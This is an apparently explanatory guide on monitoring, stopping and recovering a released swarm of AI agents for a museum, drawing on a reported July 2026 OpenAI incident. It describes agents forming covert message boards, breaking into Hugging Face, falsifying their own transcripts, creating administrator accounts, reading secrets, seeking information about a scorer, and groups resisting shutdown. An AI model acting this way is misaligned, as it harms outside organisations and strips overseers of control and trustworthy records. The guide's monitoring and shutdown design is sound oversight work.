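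The commenters also disagreed about whether the cooperation was emergent. One side pointed out that hundreds of agents with separate tasks had organised themselves without a manager. The other replied that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. Both can be right, since training probably explains why the agents were so ready to help one another, while the mailboxes and the veto rules developed through interaction. Someone with access to the model could test this by giving the same tasks to a version that wasn't trained to collaborate.

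Cotra and Newport disagree more about the future than about what happened in July. She expects more capable agents to get better at evading control, while he thinks companies can avoid the danger by not building such systems. If companies keep building them, his argument about blame still holds, but it is no reason to doubt her forecast.

### What carries over to a deliberate release

The finding that applies most directly to the museum is that agents can use an ordinary service to store and share information. Before a release, the museum should list every system that two of its agents can both write to, including those meant for something else, such as a search history or a print queue. If it wants to keep some agents apart, it should test whether one can leave text anywhere that another can read.

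Like AISI's runs, the incident suggests that agents need an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, such as marking a vase "date unknown". They also need a way to reach a person who will answer. The July agents had no obvious way to do this and asked one another for permission instead. Nobody knows whether they would have used a reporting address, since hardly any considered reporting. The museum can test whether its own agents would report a problem by planting an exposed password in a closed world and counting how many report it. Whoever receives the reports must be able to stop the swarm, or at least wake somebody who can.

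The incident is a poor guide to how often a released swarm would attack anyone. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% joined the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The figure of over 90% applies only to agents that had already found the board, mostly while looking for ways to cheat. The museum can't use any of these rates because its agents will share a folder from the start but won't have hacking tasks, and it can choose a model with its safeguards on.

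The July records also cover less than a week on the main board, which is too short to show how a group changes over months. Any message between OpenAI's agents was a sign that isolation had failed, but the museum wants its agents to write to one another, so its staff will have to judge what the messages contain. A note asking for help with a date is harmless, but one asking other agents to approve something that only staff may approve is a reason to step in.

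## Detecting that behaviour or goals have drifted

To notice a change in the swarm, the museum's staff need to know what was normal when they released it, which measures to compare with that baseline, and how large a difference should worry them.

### Recording a baseline

A baseline is a record of how the swarm behaved before its release. The last closed-world trial is a good source if it used the same models, instructions and number of agents. The museum could save the trial's logs, every agent's files, the shared folder and several hundred catalogue entries. Staff should also save the agents' responses to a set of test situations, which they will need later to check whether goals have changed.

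The baseline has to stay fixed, because comparing each week with the one before misses slow drift. If the average length of new entries rises by a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of normal variation) each week, it is one standard deviation above the original baseline after four weeks and three above it after twelve.

A control group lets staff check whether interaction is changing the agents while the release is running. The museum could keep five of its 50 agents away from the shared folder and give them a separate copy of the catalogue. They would use the same model and receive the same news as the rest. If only the other 45 change, the messages between them are the most likely cause.

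When the museum changes a model on purpose, it needs a new baseline, because models differ in ways that look like drift. In Jones and Hauert's experiment with a decaying store, Claude and Kimi agents usually checked their inboxes, while Gemini agents checked theirs only about a quarter of the time. An operator who replaced Claude with Gemini might think the group had stopped communicating.

### What to measure

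The table lists six measures of the group. Each has an innocent explanation that staff should rule out first.

| Measure | What a change could reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and timing of messages | A joint project or a loop | A busy week |
| Who addresses whom | One agent has begun to direct others, or a faction has formed | Staff gave one agent a job that the others depend on |
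| Sameness of output | Agents are copying one another and may fail together | A new model version |
| Share of activity that nobody prompted | Agents are finding work of their own | Fewer people are writing to them |
| Tokens, storage and processes per finished entry | Agents are busy with something other than entries | Harder entries |
| Tools and stores in use | Agents have found another place to communicate | A software update added a feature |

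Even counting messages takes some care. The records of OpenAI's July 2026 message board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. METR reassembled them into a little over 70,000 messages and files, so the raw count was about 17 times too high. METR found it especially hard to tell which messages were meant for a particular agent, because the agents used many conventions, so it used a strict rule that probably missed many of them. The museum can avoid both problems by having the software that delivers each note record its sender, readers and time.

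Sameness can be expressed as the chance that two randomly chosen agents are doing the same thing. If a fraction p₁ of the agents choose the first option, p₂ the second, and so on, this chance is roughly

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Crowding in a swarm can be measured as the chance that two agents picked at random are in the same department, where the same agent can be picked twice. With 50 agents spread evenly over ten departments of a museum, this chance is 10%. If 40 of them crowd into one department, it rises to at least 64%.

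What agents read from the shared store matters more than how much they have written to it. In Jones and Hauert's runs, the store grew to more than 100 items on average, but the three agents together opened only about eight per cycle. A change in those eight could alter the group's behaviour without changing the store's size.

Jones and Hauert also used a program to collect names, capitalised phrases and invented words from everything the agents stored. The museum could compile a similar list each week. If staff delete notes after a month and a new term is still in use in the third month, the agents must be writing it into new notes, and somebody should find out what it means.

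Agents may also communicate where nobody is measuring. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on its software server, but investigators found that some agents had also shared files on outside services. A falling message count may therefore mean that agents have moved elsewhere to communicate.

To measure unprompted activity, staff need a complete log of human prompts, which Li did not have for Moltbook.

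### Testing for coordination

Suppose all 50 agents start writing about the same painter in the same week. They may have agreed to, or they may have read the same news. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test for telling a coordinated group from a mere collection of agents.

Riedl used a guessing game in which ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the total has to match a hidden target. After every round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are. If every agent responds in the same way, they all lower their guesses and then all raise them, and the total keeps jumping past the target. To hit it, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

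The test relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be some measure of the whole group now, V′ the same measure at the next reading, and X₁ to Xₙ what each agent is doing now. The score is

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

A positive score means that the group's state predicts its future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does.

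For example, two museum agents each choose paintings or sculptures every morning. They always choose the same department in some weeks and different departments in others, with each pattern lasting several weeks. Whether they match today predicts almost perfectly whether they will match tomorrow, which gives nearly one bit of information. But each agent chooses paintings half the time in either kind of week, so staff can't predict anything about tomorrow by watching only one agent. The score is therefore close to 1.

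The same score is misleading when agents copy one another. If 50 agents move in lockstep, each one predicts the group's future as well as the whole group does. If that prediction provides one bit of information, the score is 1 − 50 = −49. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that cloned or synchronised parts can supply only redundant information, which can make the score negative even when more complex coordination exists. A museum that used only this test could miss a swarm in which every agent follows a single leader, so it should also measure how similarly the agents behave.

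A positive score can also arise by chance, especially in a short record, so Riedl recalculated it after shuffling the data. One kind of shuffle shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but destroys any alignment between them. This test can't rule out shared inputs, because agents that react separately to the same feedback are also aligned. Riedl therefore also compared the groups with simple simulated agents that used the feedback to narrow down their guesses without adapting to other agents.

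Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in three versions of the game. Agents had only the rules in the first, an invented personality as well in the second, and in the third also an instruction to consider what the others might guess. In every version, the groups taken together scored above the shuffled data. The evidence for any single group was much weaker. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% test of significance, fewer than chance alone should produce. On a related measure of pairs of agents, about 32% passed.

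The results also depended on choices in the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and used the simulated agents for comparison, only the groups told to think about others still showed coordination on the pairwise measure. This result is the closest to the museum's question, and it suggests shared feedback could explain much of the apparent coordination in the other two versions.

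The test is therefore better suited to comparing designs over hundreds of closed-world runs than to monitoring one released swarm. Riedl and Rosas note that a full analysis also becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers examine pairs or triplets and may miss coordination that involves more. The museum could at least improve the comparison by replacing the simulated agents with its five isolated agents, which receive the same inputs.

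### Setting an alarm

For an ordinary measure, such as messages per hour, factories have long used a simple detector called the cumulative sum. Staff first convert each reading into z, the number of standard deviations above the baseline average. They then update a running total S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5).

An alarm sounds when S passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small random differences from accumulating, while a lasting change still builds up. A second total, with −z in place of z, detects a fall. Using both totals is called the "two-sided" form.

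The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a baseline average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The next five values of z are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. S climbs from 0.14 to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, just under 5.0, and then 5.9, which sets off the alarm. None of these readings was three standard deviations from the baseline average, so an alarm that judged each one separately at that level would not have gone off.

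The next table gives the average number of readings before each kind of alarm sounds. The figures come from the same chapter, except those for the smallest change, which come from JMP, a statistics software company.

| Change, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Alarm on any single reading beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
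| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so many operators run both. It also suits slow drift. Without random variation, the entries that lengthen by a quarter of a standard deviation a week would trigger it in the eighth week.

One false alarm in 465 readings sounds rare. But if the museum reads 50 independent measures every hour, it will get one about every

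465/50 ≈ 9.3 hours,

or 18 a week. Staff who investigate 18 false alarms a week will soon stop investigating. By a standard approximation, raising the alarm level from 5 to 9.3 would cut this to about one a month across all 50 measures, but it would take about 19 hours instead of 10 to detect a change of one standard deviation.

These figures assume that staff know the true average and standard deviation, and that one reading doesn't influence the next. Neither is quite true of a swarm. An average calculated from only 16 readings will typically be off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If staff set the average too low by that much, each measure will raise a false alarm every 139 readings, and 50 measures together will raise one every 2.8 hours. The museum should collect several weeks of readings and compare each Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings, since its agents will be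 busier when the public is writing to them.

Ten hours is also a long time compared with how quickly a swarm can act. In July 2026, 53 of OpenAI's agents found one another and posted 1,188 messages in under three hours. Because the baseline was zero messages, hourly readings would have caught the jump in the first hour or two. A change of subject in a group that already talks a great deal would be harder to detect, since a move from discussing dates to planning a break-in might barely alter the number of messages.

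Taking a reading every minute would shorten the wait to detect large changes, but it would help much less with small ones, because a count over one minute varies more relative to its average than a count over an hour. The museum needs no statistics for actions that should never happen, such as contacting a site that isn't on the approved list, because software can raise the alarm at the first attempt.

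Staff can also make the detector more sensitive straight after a release or a repair by starting S at 2.5 instead of zero. If the average has already moved by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about six readings instead of ten. False alarms become only slightly more common.

### Comparing each agent with its neighbours

These methods all need somebody to collect the readings in one place, which robotics researchers have tried to avoid. In *Generic, Scalable and Decentralized Fault Detection for Robot Swarms* (2017), Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis simulated robots that watch one another. Each robot reduces a neighbour's behaviour to a few features, such as how much it moves. An algorithm inspired by the immune system then learns to tolerate common behaviour and flag rare behaviour as a possible fault. If most of the swarm is moving, the algorithm soon flags a robot that stays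 still because its motor has failed.

The robots learn what is normal while they work, so nobody has to list every fault in advance. If the whole swarm moves on to another task, the robots learn to treat the new behaviour as normal instead of reporting each other as faulty. In the simulations, the method found faults promptly and raised few false alarms.

That flexibility is a weakness when the whole group goes wrong together. A museum agent that writes 300-word entries stands out if the others write 50-word entries, but if all 50 agents switch to 300 words, none of them looks unusual. Agents that run on the same model and read the same folder are particularly likely to change together.

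Comparing agents with their neighbours can flag the wrong ones. More than 90% of the agents already on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so this comparison would have picked out the few that refused. The museum can avoid this by also comparing each agent with its own baseline.

| | Behaves like the other agents | Behaves unlike the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches its own baseline** | No sign of drift | The others may have changed around it |
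| **Differs from its own baseline** | The whole group may have changed | This agent has changed by itself |

Staff should read the notes of an agent in the top right cell before they repair it, because it may be the only agent still doing what they asked.

### Telling changed goals from changed behaviour

An agent's goal here means the result it keeps working towards when the usual way of getting there is blocked. The definition applies whether or not the agent wants anything. Behaviour can change while the goal stays the same. If the museum acquires a thousand photographs, its agents will write less about paintings, which is no cause for alarm. A change of goal that leaves behaviour the same is harder to notice.

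Suppose the museum told its agents to make the catalogue accurate, and three months later they spend most of their time correcting dates. They may still be pursuing accuracy, because most of the errors are in dates. Or they may have learned from notes in the folder that the editor approves date corrections fastest, and now pursue approval. Either goal would produce a steady stream of correct dates, so staff could watch the corrections for a year without learning which goal the agents are pursuing.

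To find out, they need to create conditions in which the two goals lead to different actions.

| Altered condition | If the agents pursue accuracy | If the agents pursue approval |
|---|---|---|
| A note claims that the editor prefers round dates, but the records give 1847 | They keep 1847 and report the conflict | They write 1850 |
| The editor announces that she will approve nothing this week | They go on preparing corrections | They stop or look for another approver |
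| An artist's name is wrong and slow to check, while a date only needs reformatting | They check the name | They reformat the date |

A single test of this kind can mislead, because an agent that writes 1850 may have taken the note for a house rule. If the agent also stops work when the editor does and avoids difficult names, the evidence that its goal has changed is much stronger.

Staff can run these tests in a closed world, using copies of the agents saved before the release and copies saved today. If 10 of 100 old copies and 30 of 100 new ones write 1850, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With only ten copies of each, a result of one against three would be very weak evidence of drift.

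To help locate the cause, staff can give some of the old copies today's shared folder and some of the new copies the original folder. If the old copies start rounding dates as soon as they read today's folder, the cause is in the folder. If the new copies keep rounding dates with the original folder, the cause is probably in their own files or in the model. This test works only while the provider still offers the original model, so the museum should ask how long it will do so.

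Asking the agents about their goals is much easier but less reliable, as Mythos 5's answers about harming real people showed. Written reasoning is better evidence than an interview, but it can also mislead. METR's finding that most of the July agents wanted information about the scorer rests largely on what the agents wrote. A test in altered conditions could have checked this by giving the same agents the scorer's code at the start. The finding would be much more secure if they had then left Hugging Face alone, but the test couldn't be run because OpenAI had made the model inaccessible.

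As in the simulated towns, agents may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Staff can reduce this risk by building the test situations from real entries and emails in the logs, changing them as little as possible.

### What it costs to read the records

After an alarm, somebody has to read what the agents wrote, and in a large swarm that can cost more than running the agents. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

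At the same price per agent, the museum would pay about $15,000 to examine 50 agents after an incident of similar length, or about $1.1 million a year to examine them continuously. The real cost should be lower, because agents that edit a catalogue produce shorter records than agents that spend days trying to break into software, and because METR's AI readers went through everything many times. They made twelve full passes in the final analysis alone, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts.

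Time was a limit as well as money. The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR's investigators couldn't read much of what some of the passes found, including the one on large joint projects. The messages were also hard to read, because many were long strings of capitals, abbreviations and numbers that made little sense without the surrounding transcript. The museum should therefore decide which questions it needs answered before it pays for the reading.

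METR calls its AI readers "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The check for falsified records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

The answers also depended on how strictly the readers interpreted the question. On a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. If the provider updates the model that reads the logs, or staff reword its instructions, the measured rate could therefore jump from 20% to 50% without any change in the swarm's behaviour. After any such change, staff should have the new reader recheck part of the baseline.

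Operators can estimate how much a log-reading model misses by planting known cases in copies of the logs. If the model finds 40 of 50 planted cases, it misses about a fifth of cases like those, and probably more of the subtle ones. It would also be wise to read the logs with a different model from the one that runs the swarm, since a model may share the blind spots of its own copies.

Good records make all of this easier. METR's transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so METR had to estimate the times from clues such as clock readings that the agents had come across. In its own check, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The museum's software can avoid this by recording the time of each action as it happens.

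### Who looks, and how often

People can notice a change that affects most of the group by reading a few random messages. By METR's estimate, about 60% of the traffic on the July message board concerned the attack on Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July. A person reading five random messages that afternoon, with enough context to understand them, would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of seeing at least one about the attack. Random reading is much worse at finding rare problems. If one message in 1,000 is a problem, a person who reads 20 a day has only a 2% chance of seeing one each day. Comparing agents with their neighbours works better for rare problems than for changes that affect most of the group, so the museum has a good reason to do both.

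A workable schedule for 50 agents might look like this:

| How often | Who | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | Software | Unapproved sites, new accounts, new stores and new background programs |
| Every hour | Software, which alerts the person on duty | The cumulative sums |
| Every day | One member of staff | Twenty random messages and actions, read with their context |
| Every week | Two people, one from outside the project | Entries and new terms, compared with the baseline |
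| Every month, and after any change of model | The same two people | The tests in altered conditions |

The first weeks deserve more attention than later ones, because staff are still learning what normal behaviour looks like in the open world and because groups can diverge within a week, as Akkil and colleagues' groups did. The person from outside the project matters more as time goes on, because staff who read the agents' notes every day get used to them. A phrase that would have startled staff in the first week may no longer seem odd to them in the tenth.

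Every alarm also needs a deadline and a named person to answer it. If nobody answers within an hour, the software could hold back everything the agents try to publish until somebody does.

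## Stopping the swarm and recovering from what it did

The person who answers an alarm has to decide whether to step in at once or give the swarm time to settle. Researchers who study how people control robot swarms say that stepping in too early can make things worse. They use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit a swarm can get from being left alone for a while after each command.

### When to step in

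In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to steer 40 simulated robots around a field and find hidden targets. When a volunteer ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random angle. Every two seconds, each robot turned towards the average direction of itself and its neighbours, so the robots' directions gradually converged until the next order introduced errors again.

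Suppose an order leaves the robots' directions 80 degrees apart and averaging halves the difference every two seconds. A volunteer who gives a new order every four seconds never gets the difference below 20 degrees, while one who waits 12 seconds gets it down to about 1 degree.

In one condition, orders reached the robots ten seconds late and the volunteers' view of the field was ten seconds old. Volunteers gave about 18 direction orders, compared with 28 without the delay, and the robots kept together better. But the volunteers found only 16.7 targets on average, down from 19.9. When the display also predicted where each robot was heading, volunteers still gave few orders and found 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the result without a delay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together, but not that waiting helps it find more targets.

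Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of simple mathematical systems and showed how to calculate the best moment for the next command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to time their commands close to that moment, especially if a display shows how closely the robots agree. For swarms too complicated for this calculation, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests an estimate based on the time since the last command, how accurate the robots' headings are and how well the robots keep together.

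These experiments used robots with fixed rules, so they are only an analogy for AI agents, though a plausible one. If the museum changes its rule for writing dates, the shared folder will still be full of notes about the old rule. If staff change the rule again the next day, agents will find notes about three rules. Given time, most feuds between Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also ended in a truce, but feuds between older models often never settled. Staff should therefore wait only if closed-world trials have shown that this swarm usually settles, and should decide beforehand how long to wait.

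Neglect benevolence applies to commands that steer a running swarm, so it doesn't justify delaying a full stop. Waiting is not defensible if the agents are harming outsiders, gaining access to new systems or copying themselves, or if staff can't tell what the agents are doing. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours.

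OpenAI now requires staff to justify letting a suspicious run continue. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers an alert.

A small calculation shows why this rule makes sense. Suppose an hour's pause costs the museum $2,000 in lost work, while another hour of a real break-in would cost $400,000. Pausing is cheaper if the probability that the alert is genuine exceeds

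2,000/400,000 = 0.5%.

The museum should then pause even if 99 in 100 such alerts are false. This doesn't apply to an alert about longer catalogue entries, because another hour of long entries does almost no harm.

### Five ways to stop a swarm

| Method | How it works | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast order | Software tells every agent to stop | Agents that the order doesn't reach |
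| Expiring permissions | Staff stop renewing the agents' access | Jobs that agents have already started elsewhere |
| Cutting resources | The provider closes the account that pays for the model | Scripts that don't use the model, and agents with another account |
| Isolating the network | Staff block all traffic in and out | Agents inside the barrier and copies outside it |
| Safe default action | A robot that loses its signal lands, parks or returns by itself | Robots with faulty sensors or motors |

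A broadcast order is the quickest method, but it assumes that every agent can receive it. Most research on directing robot swarms makes the same assumption, as *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) points out. If an order reaches each of 1,200 agents with 99% reliability, it leaves an average of

1,200 × 0.01 = 12

agents running. The chance that it stops all of them is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the order could miss only about one agent in 23,000.

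If twelve agents each started one new agent an hour, and the new agents did the same, there would be 1,200 again in less than seven hours.

Sending the order a second time would cut the average number of agents left running from 12 to 0.12 if each failure were independent. If the 12 agents are running on a machine that staff don't know about, repeating the order won't reach them. Staff therefore need an up-to-date list of where agents are running. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down every job using the research model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

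If permissions expire, staff can cut off the agents without having to reach them. Suppose each agent's access to email, files and websites lasts 15 minutes and a server keeps renewing it. When staff switch off the renewals, every agent loses access within 15 minutes. If the renewals are spread evenly over time, 800 of the 1,200 agents still have access after 5 minutes and 400 after 10.

When agents' permissions expire or are withdrawn, jobs they have already started elsewhere continue. In July, agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and withdrawing the agents' own permissions would not have removed it. Expiry also fails if agents can issue permissions themselves, as some of OpenAI's agents could after finding a leftover key. Agents should therefore have no access to the machine that issues permissions.

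Closing the account that pays for the model stops nearly all the agents' decisions at once, because an agent can't choose an action without calling the model. This is probably the museum's best first step. The files stay as they were, which helps the investigation, but scripts the agents started keep running until staff end them.

Isolating the network protects outsiders even while agents are still running. Staff have to block indirect routes as well as direct ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a server meant for installing software. Isolation can also cause a swarm that replaces missing members to grow, because agents on each side of the barrier may conclude that the others have stopped running and start new ones.

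A robot's safest response depends on what it is doing. Walker and colleagues' stop command switched off the motors, which is fine for wheeled robots but would make a drone fall. A drone might instead hover and then land, and it must be able to do this without a signal. The operator must also choose how many missed signals should trigger the default. Suppose a robot expects one signal a second and misses 5% of them at random. If three misses in a row trigger the default, the robot will stop needlessly about every 2.3 hours. If it takes five, this will happen about every 39 days, and the robot will react only two seconds later in a real emergency.

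The museum should combine methods that fail for different reasons. If a stop order and the expiry of permissions each missed 1% of agents, independently of each other, only 0.12 of the 1,200 agents would escape both on average. A copy running on an unknown machine with a stranger's password could still escape both.

### The worm at Xerox

*The "Worm" Programs: Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) gives the most useful account of an emergency stop. It describes programs that spread across idle computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The centre had more than 100 networked computers, many of which only ran memory tests at night. Each worm was a program whose segments ran on different machines. A segment searched for an idle machine, sent it a request to restart, and then sent it a copy of the program. If a segment stopped communicating, the others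 treated it as failed and replaced it.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. If somebody restarted one, it ran briefly before the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. Each new segment crashed immediately, so the worm remained incomplete and kept searching for more machines. Nobody knew which computers were still running it, and some were in locked rooms.

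Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. From a separate program, they sent a message over the network that stopped every worm, whatever else it was doing. But 100 crashed machines remained around the building. They could not be restarted over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

The stop worked under favourable conditions. The worm was confined to computers that the message could reach, and every working segment contained the code that responded to it. If the corruption had damaged that code too, the message might have had no effect. The worm's code also carried out the command automatically, whereas an AI agent that receives "stop" as a message in its mailbox may misunderstand it or argue with it. The museum should therefore build the command into the harness, which can stop calling the model.

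Shoch and Hupp also found that if somebody disconnected the cable between the two segments of a worm, each segment looked for a new partner, so one worm became two. When the cable was reconnected, twice as many machines were running worms as intended. OpenLife's plan to move copies of agents from dead machines could fail in the same way, so a trial should include cutting the network and reconnecting it.

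They then made two changes that still make sense for a swarm. They had each segment shut itself down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They also added a separate "worm watcher" that monitored the network, kept a log and could shrink or stop any worm that grew beyond set limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

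### When willing agents form an unwilling group

The Xerox segments followed fixed rules, but a group of agents that choose their actions can be harder to stop than any of its members. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each let a person stop them can form a group that won't.

Their model extends a standard one for a single agent, in which the agent wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately or let the person decide. Suppose an entry written by a museum agent has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its curator and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Publishing immediately is worth an average of

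0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

If the curator always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to the agent, because she publishes the good entry and stops the bad one. The agent therefore does better by accepting her control. If she were wrong more than 40% of the time, it would do better to publish without asking.

Suppose that several such agents, each working for a different curator, want the only free place on the museum's front page. If one publishes immediately, it takes the place. If several do, one of them gets it at random. If all wait, the museum picks one at random, and that agent's curator then decides. With four agents, waiting is worth at most 6/4 = 1.5 points to each. An agent that publishes while the other three wait gets 2. If any other agent publishes, waiting is worth nothing, so publishing is always better. All four agents therefore publish,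 although each would have waited if it had been alone.

This simplified example is not from the paper. It assumes that agents compete for something, expect one another to act, and choose whatever gives the best average result. Language models don't reliably calculate this way. Agrawal and colleagues identify conditions under which a group becomes unwilling to stop, so their result doesn't apply to every group.

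Staff should avoid stop systems that need the agents' cooperation, and should remove races between agents where possible. If the museum kept the front page closed until every curator had decided, an agent would gain nothing by publishing early. Staff should also stop all the agents at once. If staff ask them one at a time, each agent has a reason to worry about what the others will do in the meantime.

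### Preserving records and finding residue

Once the agents have stopped, staff should copy everything before cleaning up, including logs, the agents' files, the shared folder, lists of running programs and anything the agents put on outside sites. The copies should go somewhere no agent can write to, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI's investigation shows why the order matters. Its staff had preserved files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage, and on 20 July they found in those files the credentials that tied the agents to the Hugging Face attack. If staff had deleted the files instead, they might have taken longer to realise that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

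The next step is to find what the agents left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff ended six running jobs and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They still had to rebuild the affected group of machines, along with its database and storage, because they couldn't be sure that removing known items was enough. One overlooked file can matter a great deal, as it did when a different model used the leftover keys the day before.

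Two people who search independently can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one finds 40 leftover items, the other finds 30, and 24 items are on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60%, so her 30 items are probably about 60% of the total:

40 × 30/24 = 50.

Together they have found 46, so about four remain to be found. The estimate will be too low if some items are hard for both to find, so one person might search by account and the other by date.

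Traces a swarm leaves on other people's websites are especially hard to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes an abandoned German wiki where thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded answers to a timed test. Within hours of the first news report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites by having his own agent search for the odd names the wiki agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. He and other volunteers have since found likely activity by the agents on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class.

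Most of these finds consist of only a few posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. Volunteers can read what the agents wrote but often can't tell who ran them. OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. The museum could make its own search much easier by giving each agent a distinctive public name before the release and listing the unusual terms its agents invent, so that staff can search the web for both.

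A thorough cleanup may not last if the cause of the problem remains. When OpenAI's staff replaced the software server in July, they cleared the agents' message board without realising its importance, and agents started a new one less than 63 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Staff had not changed the impossible tasks or the model's tendency to look for other agents.

### Closing accounts

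Staff should replace every password and key that the agents could have read, not only those they are known to have used, because a missing record of use is weak evidence that nobody copied them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's stores. Staff have to start with any key that can create other keys, since replacing the rest achieves little if an agent can make new ones.

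Accounts on outside sites need more care, because the museum may lose the list of people the agent contacted if it closes an account before saving the messages. It should save the messages, change the password so that no agent can log in, and leave a notice with a contact address. If the agents used a stranger's account, the museum should tell the owner and let the owner decide what to do with it.

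### Restoring the swarm and its memory

Restarting the agents from the latest backup may bring back the drift the museum is trying to remove. In the earlier example of entries that slowly grew longer, the alarm came in the eighth week. If the museum kept only the last four weekly backups, all of them would be affected. It should therefore keep each backup for longer than its slowest alarm takes to go off, with extra time for the investigation, and keep the copy from the day of the release permanently.

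To find the last good backup, staff can run the tests in altered conditions on a copy from the middle of the period. If the copy behaves normally, the drift began later; otherwise, it began earlier. They then repeat the process on the half of the period in which the drift began. With 64 daily backups, this takes about six rounds instead of 64. The method works only if the drift persisted once it began.

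Going back to an earlier version also discards good work. If the drift began on day 40 and staff noticed on day 60, the agents may have corrected thousands of dates in those 20 days. Staff can save these changes separately and reapply those that an editor or a simple program can check against the museum's records.

Deciding what the agents may remember is harder. A note that a painting arrived in 1847 is easy to check and useful to keep, but a note that the editor approves date corrections fastest could start the same drift again, even if it is true. The museum should keep notes like the one about the editor where its researchers can read them and agents can't, because deleting them would destroy the evidence. Leaving even one in the shared folder may be enough to restart the drift, since Jones and Hauert's agents kept rewriting ideas, which then lasted far longer than any single file.

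Staff can test doubtful notes in a closed world, as they did to find the cause of drift, by giving the notes to only some copies of the restored agents. If the copies without the notes also drift, wiping the notes won't solve the problem, and the habit may come from the model's training. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Cleaning up files could not have replaced that step.

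### Telling people, and what the law requires

The museum should contact the people and organisations affected as soon as it knows the basic facts, even if the investigation will take months. They need to know what the agents did and when, which accounts the agents used, and whom to ask for help. A site owner who knows the account names can look for anything the agents left behind that the museum would miss.

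By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Outsiders had revealed some of that activity first. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the report on the German wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed it immediately. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing similar events. A company may have good reasons to confirm the facts before disclosing an incident, but the owner of an affected site can't protect it in the meantime.

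The law requires some incidents to be reported, but it would not cover everything a swarm might do:

- The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned.
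- The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
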